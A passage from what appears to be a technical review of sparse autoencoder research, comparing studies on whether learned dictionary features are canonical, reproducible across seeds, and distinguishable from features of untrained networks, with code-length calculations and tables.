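Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that cannot be broken down further. Most of their experiments used eight SAEs for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

In a method called stitching, researchers move features from wide dictionaries into narrower ones. To add a feature, they add its coefficient times its direction to the narrower dictionary's reconstruction. If the error falls, the narrower dictionary was missing something. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary already represented the same information and the sum now counts it twice, so the feature has to replace an old one instead.

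Trying every combination would take too long, so they sorted the features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as new if its cosine with every direction in the narrower dictionary was below 0.7. For two public dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, they lowered the cut-off to 0.4.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrowest, which has 768. One of these new features responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the narrower dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. Adding all the new features to the narrower dictionary cut its error by almost 10 per cent. The wider dictionary's error is 18 per cent lower than the narrower one's, so roughly half of the improvement came from new features and the rest from replacing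 old ones. A narrow dictionary therefore omits some information altogether, rather than just summarising it more coarsely.

Some of the replacements resembled several narrow features at once, which suggests that the wider dictionary had combined them. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, uses two features to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations uses only one. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations, even though colour and shape are simpler.

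Counting bits does not recover the separate colour and shape features. If the nine combinations are equally common, coding each feature separately takes 5.51 bits per object with six features and 4.53 with nine. In the earlier two-concept model, separate coding favoured the unsplit dictionary when the concepts were independent. Colour and shape are independent too, but the three colours exclude one another, and separate codes waste bits by ignoring that dependence. A joint code takes log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, with either dictionary. With separate coding, including the decoder's bits favours the six features only on small data sets. At 768 numbers per direction and 8 bits per number, the nine features' shorter codes offset the bits for their three extra directions after about 19,000 objects.

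Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 directions of one of their dictionaries instead of on activations. It had 2,304 features and used four per direction on average. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It also split a feature for Android, the operating system, into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

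In an automated test on 1,000 features, a language model read descriptions of a feature's parts and had to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The four wrong candidates were random features, so this shows only that the parts were broadly relevant. The meta-SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the other 45 per cent could include a component for Einstein himself. The experiment therefore shows that many wide features share parts, but not that they consist entirely of those parts.

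### What code length would choose

Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose the dictionary width that suits their task. In their probing tests, the effect of width on accuracy varied between data sets. Code length could in principle give a more general answer, and their published figures are enough for a rough calculation. In the table, the code for the features is L0 × (7 + log₂ D) bits per token. The last column adds the bits needed to encode the residual, assuming a normal distribution with equal variance in each of 768 directions, and compares the total with that of the narrowest dictionary.

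| Width | L0 | Squared error | Code for the features (bits) | Total with residual, compared with width 768 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 584 | 0 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 788 | +3 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 904 | −25 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 926 | −54 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 958 | −75 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 1,035 | −30 |

The code for the features gets longer with each increase in width, so a researcher who sets an error tolerance would always pick the narrowest of these dictionaries that meets it. (Ayonrinde and colleagues' full procedure would also tune the sparsity at each width.) If Alice sends the residual too, the dictionary of 49,152 features, which is the one whose features the meta-SAE decomposed, has the shortest code. Its code is 45 bits shorter than the widest dictionary's, but about 35 of those bits come from a difference of 1.5 in L0, which another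 training run could change.

### Two explanations of one activation

An activation can have several explanations even when the dictionary is fixed. Suppose three of its directions satisfy d₃ = d₂ − 3d₁, ignoring the convention that directions have unit length. Then

d₁ + d₂ = 4d₁ + d₃

Both sides describe the same activation with two active features and no error, so they tie on sparsity and accuracy. The SAE's encoder returns one of the two descriptions, but a different encoder trained for the same decoder might return the other. The choice matters because researchers label each feature separately, and d₂ and d₃ may have unrelated labels.

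The October 2024 forum post that described this problem proposed code length as the tie-breaker. Suppose d₁, when active, has a coefficient near 1 a quarter of the time and near 4 one time in 64. Encoding the coefficient near 1 takes 2 bits and encoding the one near 4 takes 6, so the left-hand explanation is 4 bits shorter if d₂ and d₃ are equally common. If d₃ is more than 16 times as common as d₂, the right-hand explanation is shorter.

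The post's example from a real Gemma 2 dictionary is less convincing. There the relation held approximately, with 0.01 in place of 3. The two coefficients of d₁ would be 1 and 1.01, which usually round to the same value at the precisions discussed earlier, so only the frequencies of the other two features could decide between the two explanations. Taken literally, the relation also makes d₂ and d₃ almost the same direction, yet the automatic label for one described symbols and the label for the other described expressions of inability. This casts as much doubt on the labels as on the choice of explanation.

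### When only one dictionary is efficient

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea that a network has one true set of concepts. They assume that every activation is a sum

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

where each *a* is the direction of an underlying concept, each *z* is its strength, and at most *K* of the *M* strengths are above zero. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. This rules out the ambiguity in the previous example, where 3d₁ − d₂ + d₃ is exactly zero.

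Their first theorem requires every set of *K* concepts to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of smaller subspaces. Concepts that are either on or off fail this condition, because each set of them produces only one activation. No finite collection of inputs can strictly meet the condition, so it is an idealisation.

Suppose a rival dictionary reproduces every activation exactly and also has no near-cancelling combinations. Peng and colleagues prove that:

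- it cannot manage with fewer than *K* active features on every input;
- if it has *M* features and never uses more than *K*, it is the true dictionary, up to the order of the features;
- if it has fewer than *M* features, some input needs at least 2K of them.

To prove the last part, the researchers link each concept to the learned directions needed to rebuild it. Any group of up to 2*K* concepts must link to at least as many learned directions as there are concepts, because otherwise the concepts' directions could not be independent. If the rival never needed 2*K* features at once, any group of up to *K* concepts would also link to fewer than 2*K* learned directions. Every concept could then have a learned direction of its own, so the rival would need at least *M* features after all. The researchers first proved restricted versions of the theorems, AI then proved the final versions, and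 the researchers published proofs that a computer can check.

Peng and colleagues call the maximum number of active features the "description length". This maximum is not measured in bits, and it differs from L0, which is an average. A smaller dictionary might need 2*K* features on a few unusual inputs and far fewer on the rest, so the theorem does not show that the true dictionary has the shortest code. It also does not rule out larger dictionaries that use *K* or more features.

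### Which concepts a small dictionary finds

Real dictionaries are probably too narrow and always leave some error. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a further result, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs that contain concept *i*, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all concepts except the *m* most common. A dictionary of width *m* recovers concept *i* if

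pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for a constant *C* that does not depend on *m* or *M*. Recovery means that some learned feature has nearly the same direction as the concept and is active on nearly the same inputs. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more concepts, starting with the most common.

The result assumes that the dictionary uses at most *K* features at once, the same number as the true dictionary, and that its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also assumes that the concepts' strengths vary smoothly and that each concept occurs reasonably often without any given other concept, since no method could separate two concepts that always appear together.

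The number of concepts the guarantee covers grows slowly with dictionary size. If the *i*th most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i² ≤ m/C. Ignoring *C*, a dictionary of 4,096 features is guaranteed to recover only about 64 concepts, and one of 131,072 features about 360. But with 32 concepts present at a time, the value of *C* in the proof is above 10⁷⁷, so taken literally the guarantee covers no concepts at any width that anyone could train.

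Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and they trained SAEs on artificial data to see what happens in practice. One setting had 4,096 concepts, with eight present in each input. When concept frequencies fell off moderately fast, about 95 per cent of each dictionary's features had a match in every wider dictionary. Features were matched by when and how strongly they were active. The theorem is therefore best read as a reason to expect a pattern that still has to be tested.

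### Tests on embedding models

They looked for the pattern in two embedding models, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into one vector for use in search. For each model they trained SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072, on about 90 million questions, answers and passages.

A feature counted as persistent if it had a match in every wider dictionary. Matching features had to have directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each feature could match only one feature in the other dictionary. At width 4,096, 72.6 per cent of the Gemini features and 69.4 per cent of the Nemotron features were persistent.

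This is compatible with the findings of Leask and colleagues, who used the same cut-off for GPT-2. They counted the features of a wide dictionary that are missing from a narrow one, while Peng and colleagues counted the features of a narrow dictionary that remain in wider ones. The 2,974 persistent Gemini features could match at most 2.3 per cent of the features at width 131,072, so the widest dictionary can keep most of the old features even though almost all of its features are different ones.

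The share of persistent features also depends on dictionary width and sparsity. In the main experiment, dictionaries with up to 4,096 features had 32 active features at a time, the next three sizes had 64, and the two largest had 128. As a check, the team retrained three of the narrower dictionaries with 128 active features and compared them with the same wider dictionaries. The table gives the percentage of persistent features.

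| Width | Gemini, original sparsity | Gemini, 128 active | Nemotron, original sparsity | Nemotron, 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2 | 43.2 | 50.6 | 41.0 |
| 4,096 | 72.6 | 58.7 | 69.4 | 63.6 |
| 32,768 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 41.5 |

The 70 per cent figure is the highest among these three widths, and it drops to about 60 per cent when the narrow dictionary has more active features. The share at 32,768 is lower even though features at that width needed matches in only two wider dictionaries. One hundred per cent would be too much to expect, because dictionaries of the same width also differ when the random seed changes.

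A cosine of 0.7 is far above chance in thousands of dimensions, but it is a loose standard for calling two features the same. A learned direction that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each. A feature for "pet" could therefore count as persistent because a wider dictionary has a feature for "pet and cat". Matching features by their activity helps check for this, since a feature active only on cats would correlate less well with one active on all pets. When a match required an activity correlation of at least 0.7, 59.7 per cent of the Gemini features and 66.4 per cent of the Nemotron features persisted at width 4,096, so most of the persistence is not just an effect of comparing directions.

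More common features were also more likely to persist, as the recovery principle implies. But common features have more training examples, which might make them more stable whether or not they correspond to underlying concepts.

The team next trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different data: the full collection, the data sets drawn from Wikipedia, the data sets from other sources, and two random groups of data sets. Between 26 and 59 per cent of the directions matched across pairs of these dictionaries. For principal components, the perpendicular directions that capture the most variance, the share was at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent. Similar data therefore does not automatically produce the overlap seen between SAEs. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, though, because when two of them capture nearly the same variance, a small change in the data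 can rotate both.

All these results come from models that produce one vector per text. Peng and colleagues suggest repeating the tests on activations inside language models, where most of the disputes about SAEs arose.

### Parent features that vanish and return

Broad features are the ones that splitting seems to destroy. Peng and colleagues extend the recovery principle to families of concepts in which a parent, such as "animal", is present whenever one of its children is. They prove that a wide enough dictionary has features that are active on the parent and on each child. The directions are less certain, because

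z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

If a₁ is the parent and a₂ the child, both sides use two features, and for any positive λ each feature is active on the same inputs on both sides. The dictionary can therefore subtract some of the parent's direction from the child's without changing when either feature is active.

The team tested this on three hierarchies with known labels: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they found the single feature that detected it best. The average F1 was highest at a width of 65,536 or 131,072 at every level of all three hierarchies, so narrow features had not replaced the broad ones in the widest dictionaries. In the widest Gemini dictionary, they also found 114,762 pairs of features that looked like parent and child, some of which formed a chain from food to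 potatoes to hash browns.

For some letters, the parent feature disappeared at intermediate widths. The table shows how often the best Gemini feature for words beginning with "a" was active on words with each of four beginnings.

| Width | Active features | "ah" (%) | "ab" (%) | "ap" (%) | "as" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100 | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100 | 24 | 34 | 39 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100 | 95 | 93 | 98 |

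At width 2,048, separate features covered most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and each feature's direction included some of the direction for "a". Peng and colleagues call such mixtures "molecules" and the underlying concepts "atoms". In their account, a small dictionary has one molecule for the whole family, a medium one has a molecule for each child, and a large one separates the parent from its children.

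But the largest dictionary also used four times as many active features as the other two. When the team allowed 128 active features at the smaller widths too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that feature splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features. The return of the parent feature is therefore not evidence for the effect of width.

Decomposing one dictionary's features into another's does not establish which set the network uses, because whenever two sets of directions overlap, a researcher can write some members of either set as sums of members of the other. Peng and colleagues took a feature related to the word "transform" from the 4,096-wide dictionary and rebuilt it from 17 features of the widest dictionary, including features for the Transformers films and for electrical transformers. Leask and colleagues did the reverse, breaking features of wide dictionaries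 into parts that resembled the features of narrow ones. Peng and colleagues treat the widest dictionary's features as stand-ins for the concepts, and describe this part of their work as illustrative.

### Whether the number of features levels off

If a network has a fixed set of concepts, the number of features should stop growing once the dictionary is large enough. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested this with a count that gives less weight to weak and rare features. They take each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity, summed over all inputs, and calculate

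F = exp(− Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give an *F* of 4. Three features with shares of 90, 5 and 5 per cent give about 1.5. The entropy here measures how evenly the features share the activity, so *F* is not a code length for individual activations.

They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons to solve three small parity problems, in which the answer depends on whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even. They then trained SAEs with widths from 32 to 1,024 and different L1 penalties. With a penalty of 0.1 or somewhat more, *F* levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing at every width, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features.

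Bereska and colleagues interpret the levelling off of *F* as a sign that it measures the network's own structure, and the continued growth as feature splitting. The result supports a weaker conclusion, because the researcher chooses the penalty, and whether *F* has a limit depends on that choice. Bereska and colleagues also advise against comparing counts from SAEs with different settings. Two dictionaries could have the same *F* and no directions in common, so a stable count does not show that the features are stable.

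Peng and colleagues reduced splitting by allowing more active features, whereas in Bereska and colleagues' work a weaker penalty seemed to increase it. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured different things. Peng and colleagues checked whether a broad feature was still active on all its cases, while Bereska and colleagues counted features. A weak penalty could raise that count by spreading the activity over many directions without making any of them narrower.

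### Why efficient dictionaries can still mix concepts

The previous section described cases in which the most efficient dictionary mixes several concepts in one feature. Peng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the most efficient dictionary is the true one. The cases don't contradict this proof because each breaks at least one of its conditions.

The recovery principle covers common concepts only when the concepts left out of the dictionary are rare. In the example with three concepts and two features, concepts 1, 2 and 3 are present in 40, 45 and 45 per cent of inputs. The dictionary has no room for concept 1, the least common, so T(2) is 0.40. The principle then covers only concepts with a frequency of at least 0.40 × *C*, which excludes all three if *C* is above 1.125.

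In *Sparse but Wrong*, the dictionary was wide enough, but the SAE whose features were all mixtures could use fewer than half as many features at once as there were concepts present. Peng and colleagues assume that this limit is high enough to use as many features as there are concepts present. In their simulations, features persisted much less well when the limit was far too low.

Absorption occurred without either of these shortages, but richness was missing. One feature could represent "short" and "starts with S" together without error only because the strengths of the two concepts did not vary separately.

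This last condition matters most for code length, because a wider dictionary does not remove the problem. Peng and colleagues use the example of a parent concept, "pet", with the children "cat" and "dog". If each concept is either present or absent, with no variation in strength, two features, "pet and cat" and "pet and dog", reproduce every activation exactly. Suppose each animal appears in 10 per cent of inputs, never both together. With separate coding, the two mixed features take 0.94 bits per input, while three features for the pure concepts take 1.66. With joint coding, both sets take the same number of bits per input, but the pure concepts need extra bits to describe a third direction, so the mixed features still give the shorter code. The shortest code therefore has no feature for "pet", however wide the dictionary, unless the strength of "pet" varies separately from the strengths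 of "cat" and "dog".

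## Dictionaries from different random seeds and from untrained networks

Two SAEs with the same width, training data and training objective can learn different features if they start from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how often this happens.

### How many features come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model from EleutherAI. Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed for the starting weights differed. Because two dictionaries can list the same features in different orders, the researchers matched features with the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature with exactly one in the other dictionary so that the total cosine similarity is as high as possible. They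 ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder weights, which determine when each feature is active. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

Two dictionaries trained from different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. Across nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a typical dictionary's features had no match in any of the other eight dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Wider dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

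Features found by many seeds were easier to interpret on average, but some unmatched features were also interpretable. One seed had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other seed responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher who trains only one SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another seed would have found.

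### Agreement on subspaces

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other dictionaries. About 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. This test ignores the encoder, so the figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

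The unstable features mattered less to the network. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than deleting a quarter as many stable features. They were also active less often, and their descriptions mentioned fragments of words more than three times as often.

Dictionaries trained from different seeds can contain different directions that span the same subspace. For example, any two directions in a plane can describe every point in it unless they lie on one line, so each dictionary may contain a different pair. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of one seed's unstable features fitted other seeds' unstable features almost as well. But the unstable features had an effective rank of about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, and a shared subspace that large still allows a great many possible features.

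A test on artificial data showed that features can be unstable when concepts share a plane. Of 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, 80 had their own directions and 20 shared a plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A block-sparse featurizer could avoid this instability by treating the plane as one feature. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable features arise this way.

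*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found that features in crowded regions of a dictionary were more stable across seeds, although the researchers had expected the opposite for a similar reason. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia 70M with three random seeds and measured each feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. This average was higher for the stable feature in about 82 per cent of comparisons between a stable and an unstable feature. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, whereas the next-closest directions had correlations near zero, so crowding did not merely make accidental matches easier. Lim and colleagues suggest that isolated features may be accidents of the starting weights.

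In their experiment, the share of stable features depended heavily on sparsity. It was 64 per cent with 64 active features, 56 per cent with 128 and 3 per cent with 256. Most features in the densest dictionaries were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16 per cent were stable.

All three studies trained the dictionaries for every seed on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues point out that this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match, so fully independent runs might agree less.

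### More data, and the effect of removing a feature

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. On Gemma-2-2B, the shared portion rose from 2 to 29 per cent for BatchTopK SAEs and from 28 to 47 per cent for ReLU SAEs as the data grew tenfold. Reconstruction had much less room to improve. One ReLU SAE preserved 99.3 per cent of the network's predictive performance after 5 million tokens and 99.5 per cent after 500 million.

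In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the runs probably began with the same weights, and dictionaries trained from different seeds might agree less. The paper also proves that dictionaries trained on smaller and larger samples converge as both samples grow. The proof assumes that training reaches the best solution and that there is only one, and more data alone cannot guarantee either.

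Similar directions can still have different effects on the network. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five SAEs in each of three settings on the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a feature's contribution at one layer and recorded how the model's output changed, then did the same with the matching feature from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

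Between 12 and 70 per cent of the matched pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced the second SAE with one whose directions stayed random. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with both cosines above 0.7 failed, so even features that Paulo and Belrose would count as shared can affect the output differently.

### Nearly equal codes for different features

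Going by Li's measurements, code length would also do little to distinguish the seeds. The bits in the table are L0 × (7 + log₂ D), and the ranges cover the five seeds in each setting.

| Setting | L0 | Unexplained variance (%) | Bits per token | Pairs with the same effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 552–554 | 10.4–10.5 | 10,811–10,850 | 12 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 221–225 | 9.6 | 4,328–4,407 | 41 |
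| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 76–77 | 4.5 | 1,412–1,431 | 70 |

Within each setting, the code lengths differ by less than 2 per cent and the errors are almost the same. The decoders are the same size, so including them in the code length would not separate the dictionaries. Strictly, MDL would still favour the dictionary with the shortest code, because a difference of 20 bits per token adds up to 20 million bits over a million tokens. But another seed might give an even shorter code, and there is no reason to think that such a small margin identifies the dictionary with the real features.

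When comparing SAE types, code length can favour the less reproducible dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 include two pairs of dictionaries with nearly equal error, all with 16,384 features. A JumpReLU SAE switches each feature off below a learned threshold.

| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained (%) | Bits per token | Stable features (%) | Unstable features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
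| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6 | 1,911 | 76 | 0.6 |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2 | 672 | 62 | 5.3 |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2 | 1,953 | 60 | 3.8 |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2 | 1,680 | 50 | 11.8 |

The TopK SAE has the shorter code in both pairs, so a researcher who minimised bits at a fixed error would choose it each time, even though it has fewer stable features.

These are calculations from published averages. No published study seems to report measured code lengths for the same dictionary design across several seeds. *Structuring Sparsity*, for example, mentions no repeated seeds. Separate entropies might vary more than the simple formula suggests, since they also depend on how common each feature is. Voita and Titov did check this for probes, and their ranking of ELMo's layers held across five seeds.

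### Methods designed to have one solution

If several dictionaries fit equally well, one remedy is to change the method so that only one does. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same directions and coefficients, apart from the order and sign of the features. They prove that agreement on directions does not guarantee agreement on coefficients, because for some dictionaries a different encoder can reconstruct the data just as accurately with different active features. The earlier example of one activation with two explanations shows how this can happen.

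Their positive result requires a low reconstruction error and a dictionary D that satisfies

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

for some small δ. Here z is any list of coefficients that uses only features active on one or the other of two inputs. The condition prevents these features from nearly cancelling out. Peng and colleagues made a similar assumption about every small set of directions, whereas Nelson and colleagues need it only for combinations that occur in the data. If the features also occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, any two such SAEs must nearly agree, and the remaining difference vanishes as the error goes to zero.

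They made three changes to a TopK SAE, keeping each one when they added the next. They allowed negative coefficients, added a penalty for violating the condition, and replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its coefficients over five steps. The table gives the results on Pythia 160M. The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE | Squared error | Average cosine between matched directions | Overlap of active features |
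|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On artificial data with independent random directions, the full method was almost perfectly reproducible, with an average cosine of 0.999. On Pythia it had the lowest error but agreed less between runs than the ordinary TopK SAE. Nelson and colleagues attribute the lower agreement mainly to the difficulty of optimising the method. All four versions had 40 active features out of 4,096. If Alice also sends the residual, the five-step version's code is about 99 bits per token shorter than that of the most reproducible version, so choosing by code length would again select the less reproducible dictionary.

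ConSDL, the method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026), has no encoder. It searches for the best coefficients separately for each input, then updates the directions. It also penalises features that are active together and point in similar directions. Across four vision and language models, matched directions from different seeds had an average cosine of 0.84, and their coefficients had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures were 1.9 and 13.3 per cent higher than those of the best existing design on each measure.

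### Why agreement is not proof

Agreement between runs can come from the method rather than the network, since a method that always returned the same dictionary would agree perfectly. Archetypal SAEs, a 2025 design, build each direction as a weighted average of fixed points chosen from the data, and their inventors reported that this made dictionaries more stable. But *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) found that the runs shared the same starting directions, so their dictionaries were identical before training. With random starts, Archetypal SAEs agreed less across runs than ordinary TopK SAEs did. After 50 million tokens, the average cosine distance between a direction and its nearest neighbour in the other run was about 0.35, against 0.17 for TopK SAEs.

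Without the penalty on similar features, ConSDL's dictionaries for Pythia agreed slightly more across seeds (0.84, against 0.81 with the penalty), but they contained 3,191 duplicate features.

In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, agreement between seeds correlated with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and of the true coefficients (0.99). But those data fit the methods' assumption that every input is a sparse sum of fixed directions. If a real network stores some features as curves, several runs could agree on the same poor approximation. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement alone does not establish recovery.

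Reproducibility also does not determine how detailed the features should be. On the vision model CLIP, a ReLU SAE had a broad feature for beer bottles, while ConSDL had five related features that covered details such as bottle necks and bubbles. More agreement between dictionaries trained with the same method would not show which description the network uses. Disagreement is more informative, because at most one of two different dictionaries can be the network's only true one.

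### Features of untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, changed the network instead of the SAE. They compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with three untrained versions of each. The first had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights, the second had random weights but kept the trained word embeddings, and the third had the weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so no word had a consistent representation.

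Each SAE trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with 32 features active. Heap and colleagues measured automated interpretability on 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smallest models, the untrained versions had lower interpretability scores.

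Features in the untrained networks tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every layer. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests they were more abstract. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe.

Such features may reflect sparsity already present in the text. If an input is a sparse sum of concept directions, x = Dz, a random matrix W turns it into

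Wx = (WD)z

A random network can preserve the sparsity of its input, because the directions change but the same few concepts are active. It may also add sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed word vectors and Gaussian noise through a small random network, and in both cases SAEs could represent the output more sparsely than the input at the same accuracy. They don't determine which effect is larger in language models.

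Reproducibility better separated trained networks from untrained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, although the automatic descriptions could still score well. A lack of stable features is therefore a useful warning sign, but stability would not prove that a network had learned a feature. In the equation above, W is random, yet an SAE could recover the directions WD in every run if the concepts were sparse and distinct enough.

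Another control uses a trained network but freezes part of the SAE at random values. This is the only test here in which reconstruction did well. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly frozen ones in all 30 comparisons at an L0 of 160. They were significantly better at sparse probing in only 21 and at editing the model's behaviour in 20. A code that includes the residual should therefore detect untrained directions, but it cannot determine which of several trained dictionaries is right.

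Voita and Titov compared code lengths on trained and untrained networks for probes on ELMo, but no published study seems to have done this for dictionaries. The simple formula would be no use for a design like Heap and colleagues', because it gives the same length for both networks. Every SAE for their largest Pythia model had 262,144 features with 32 active at a time, which comes to 32 × (7 + 18) = 800 bits per token whether or not the network was trained. A useful comparison would have to match the error and allow for the different scales of the activations. The untrained network could easily have the shorter code. If its activations depend mostly on the current token, identifying that token is enough to convey most of their content, and this takes at most about 16 bits with Pythia's vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. A trained network's activations also carry information about the context,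 which takes more bits to encode.

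## Whether dependence on the method makes features artefacts

Changing the random seed replaces more than half of a dictionary's features, even when the network, data and width stay the same. Other choices by the researcher also changed the result in the earlier cases. The table compares all eight cases.

| Case | Varied | Held fixed | Changed | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo probes (Voita and Titov) | Probe size, real or control tags | Network, tagged words | Code length for control tags | Real tags had the shorter code in all ten settings |
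| MNIST labels (Whitney and colleagues) | Number of labels | Three representations, probe family | The representation with the shortest code | Pixels had the longest code at both 60 and 31,936 labels |
| MNIST dictionaries (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | Width and L0 | Error, coding scheme | Features were dots, strokes or whole digits | The error, by design |
| Two concepts (Ayonrinde and colleagues) | Separate or joint coding | The four possible activations | Whether either dictionary had a shorter code | The information in the two dictionaries |
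| DINOv3 (*Structuring Sparsity*) | Block size, type of featurizer | Number of blocks and of active blocks, within each comparison | The best block size | Stable rank near 3 in large blocks |
| Three concepts (Mencattini and colleagues) | Whether a feature may mix concepts | Concepts, frequencies, two features | L0 and error, both lower with mixing | The true concepts |
| Growing dictionaries (Peng and colleagues) | Width, and sparsity with it | Network, data | Nearly all features of the widest dictionary were new | About 70 per cent of features at width 4,096 |
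| Random seeds (Paulo and Belrose) | Seed | Network, data, width | 58 per cent of features | 42 per cent of features |

In the rows for MNIST dictionaries, two concepts, and three concepts, the last column follows from the set-up. The other five rows contain stable results that could have turned out differently.

### From variation to artefact

An artefact reflects the method's settings instead of the network. The argument that learned features are artefacts has three steps:

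1. A researcher changes a setting, leaves the network alone, and gets different features or a different ranking.
2. The setting therefore helps to determine the result.
3. A result that depends on a setting reflects that setting instead of the network.

The first step is true in every row, but in some rows the question changed along with the answer. The best representation for 60 labels can differ from the best one for 31,936 labels without the two results conflicting. The seeds are a harder case because the question stayed the same.

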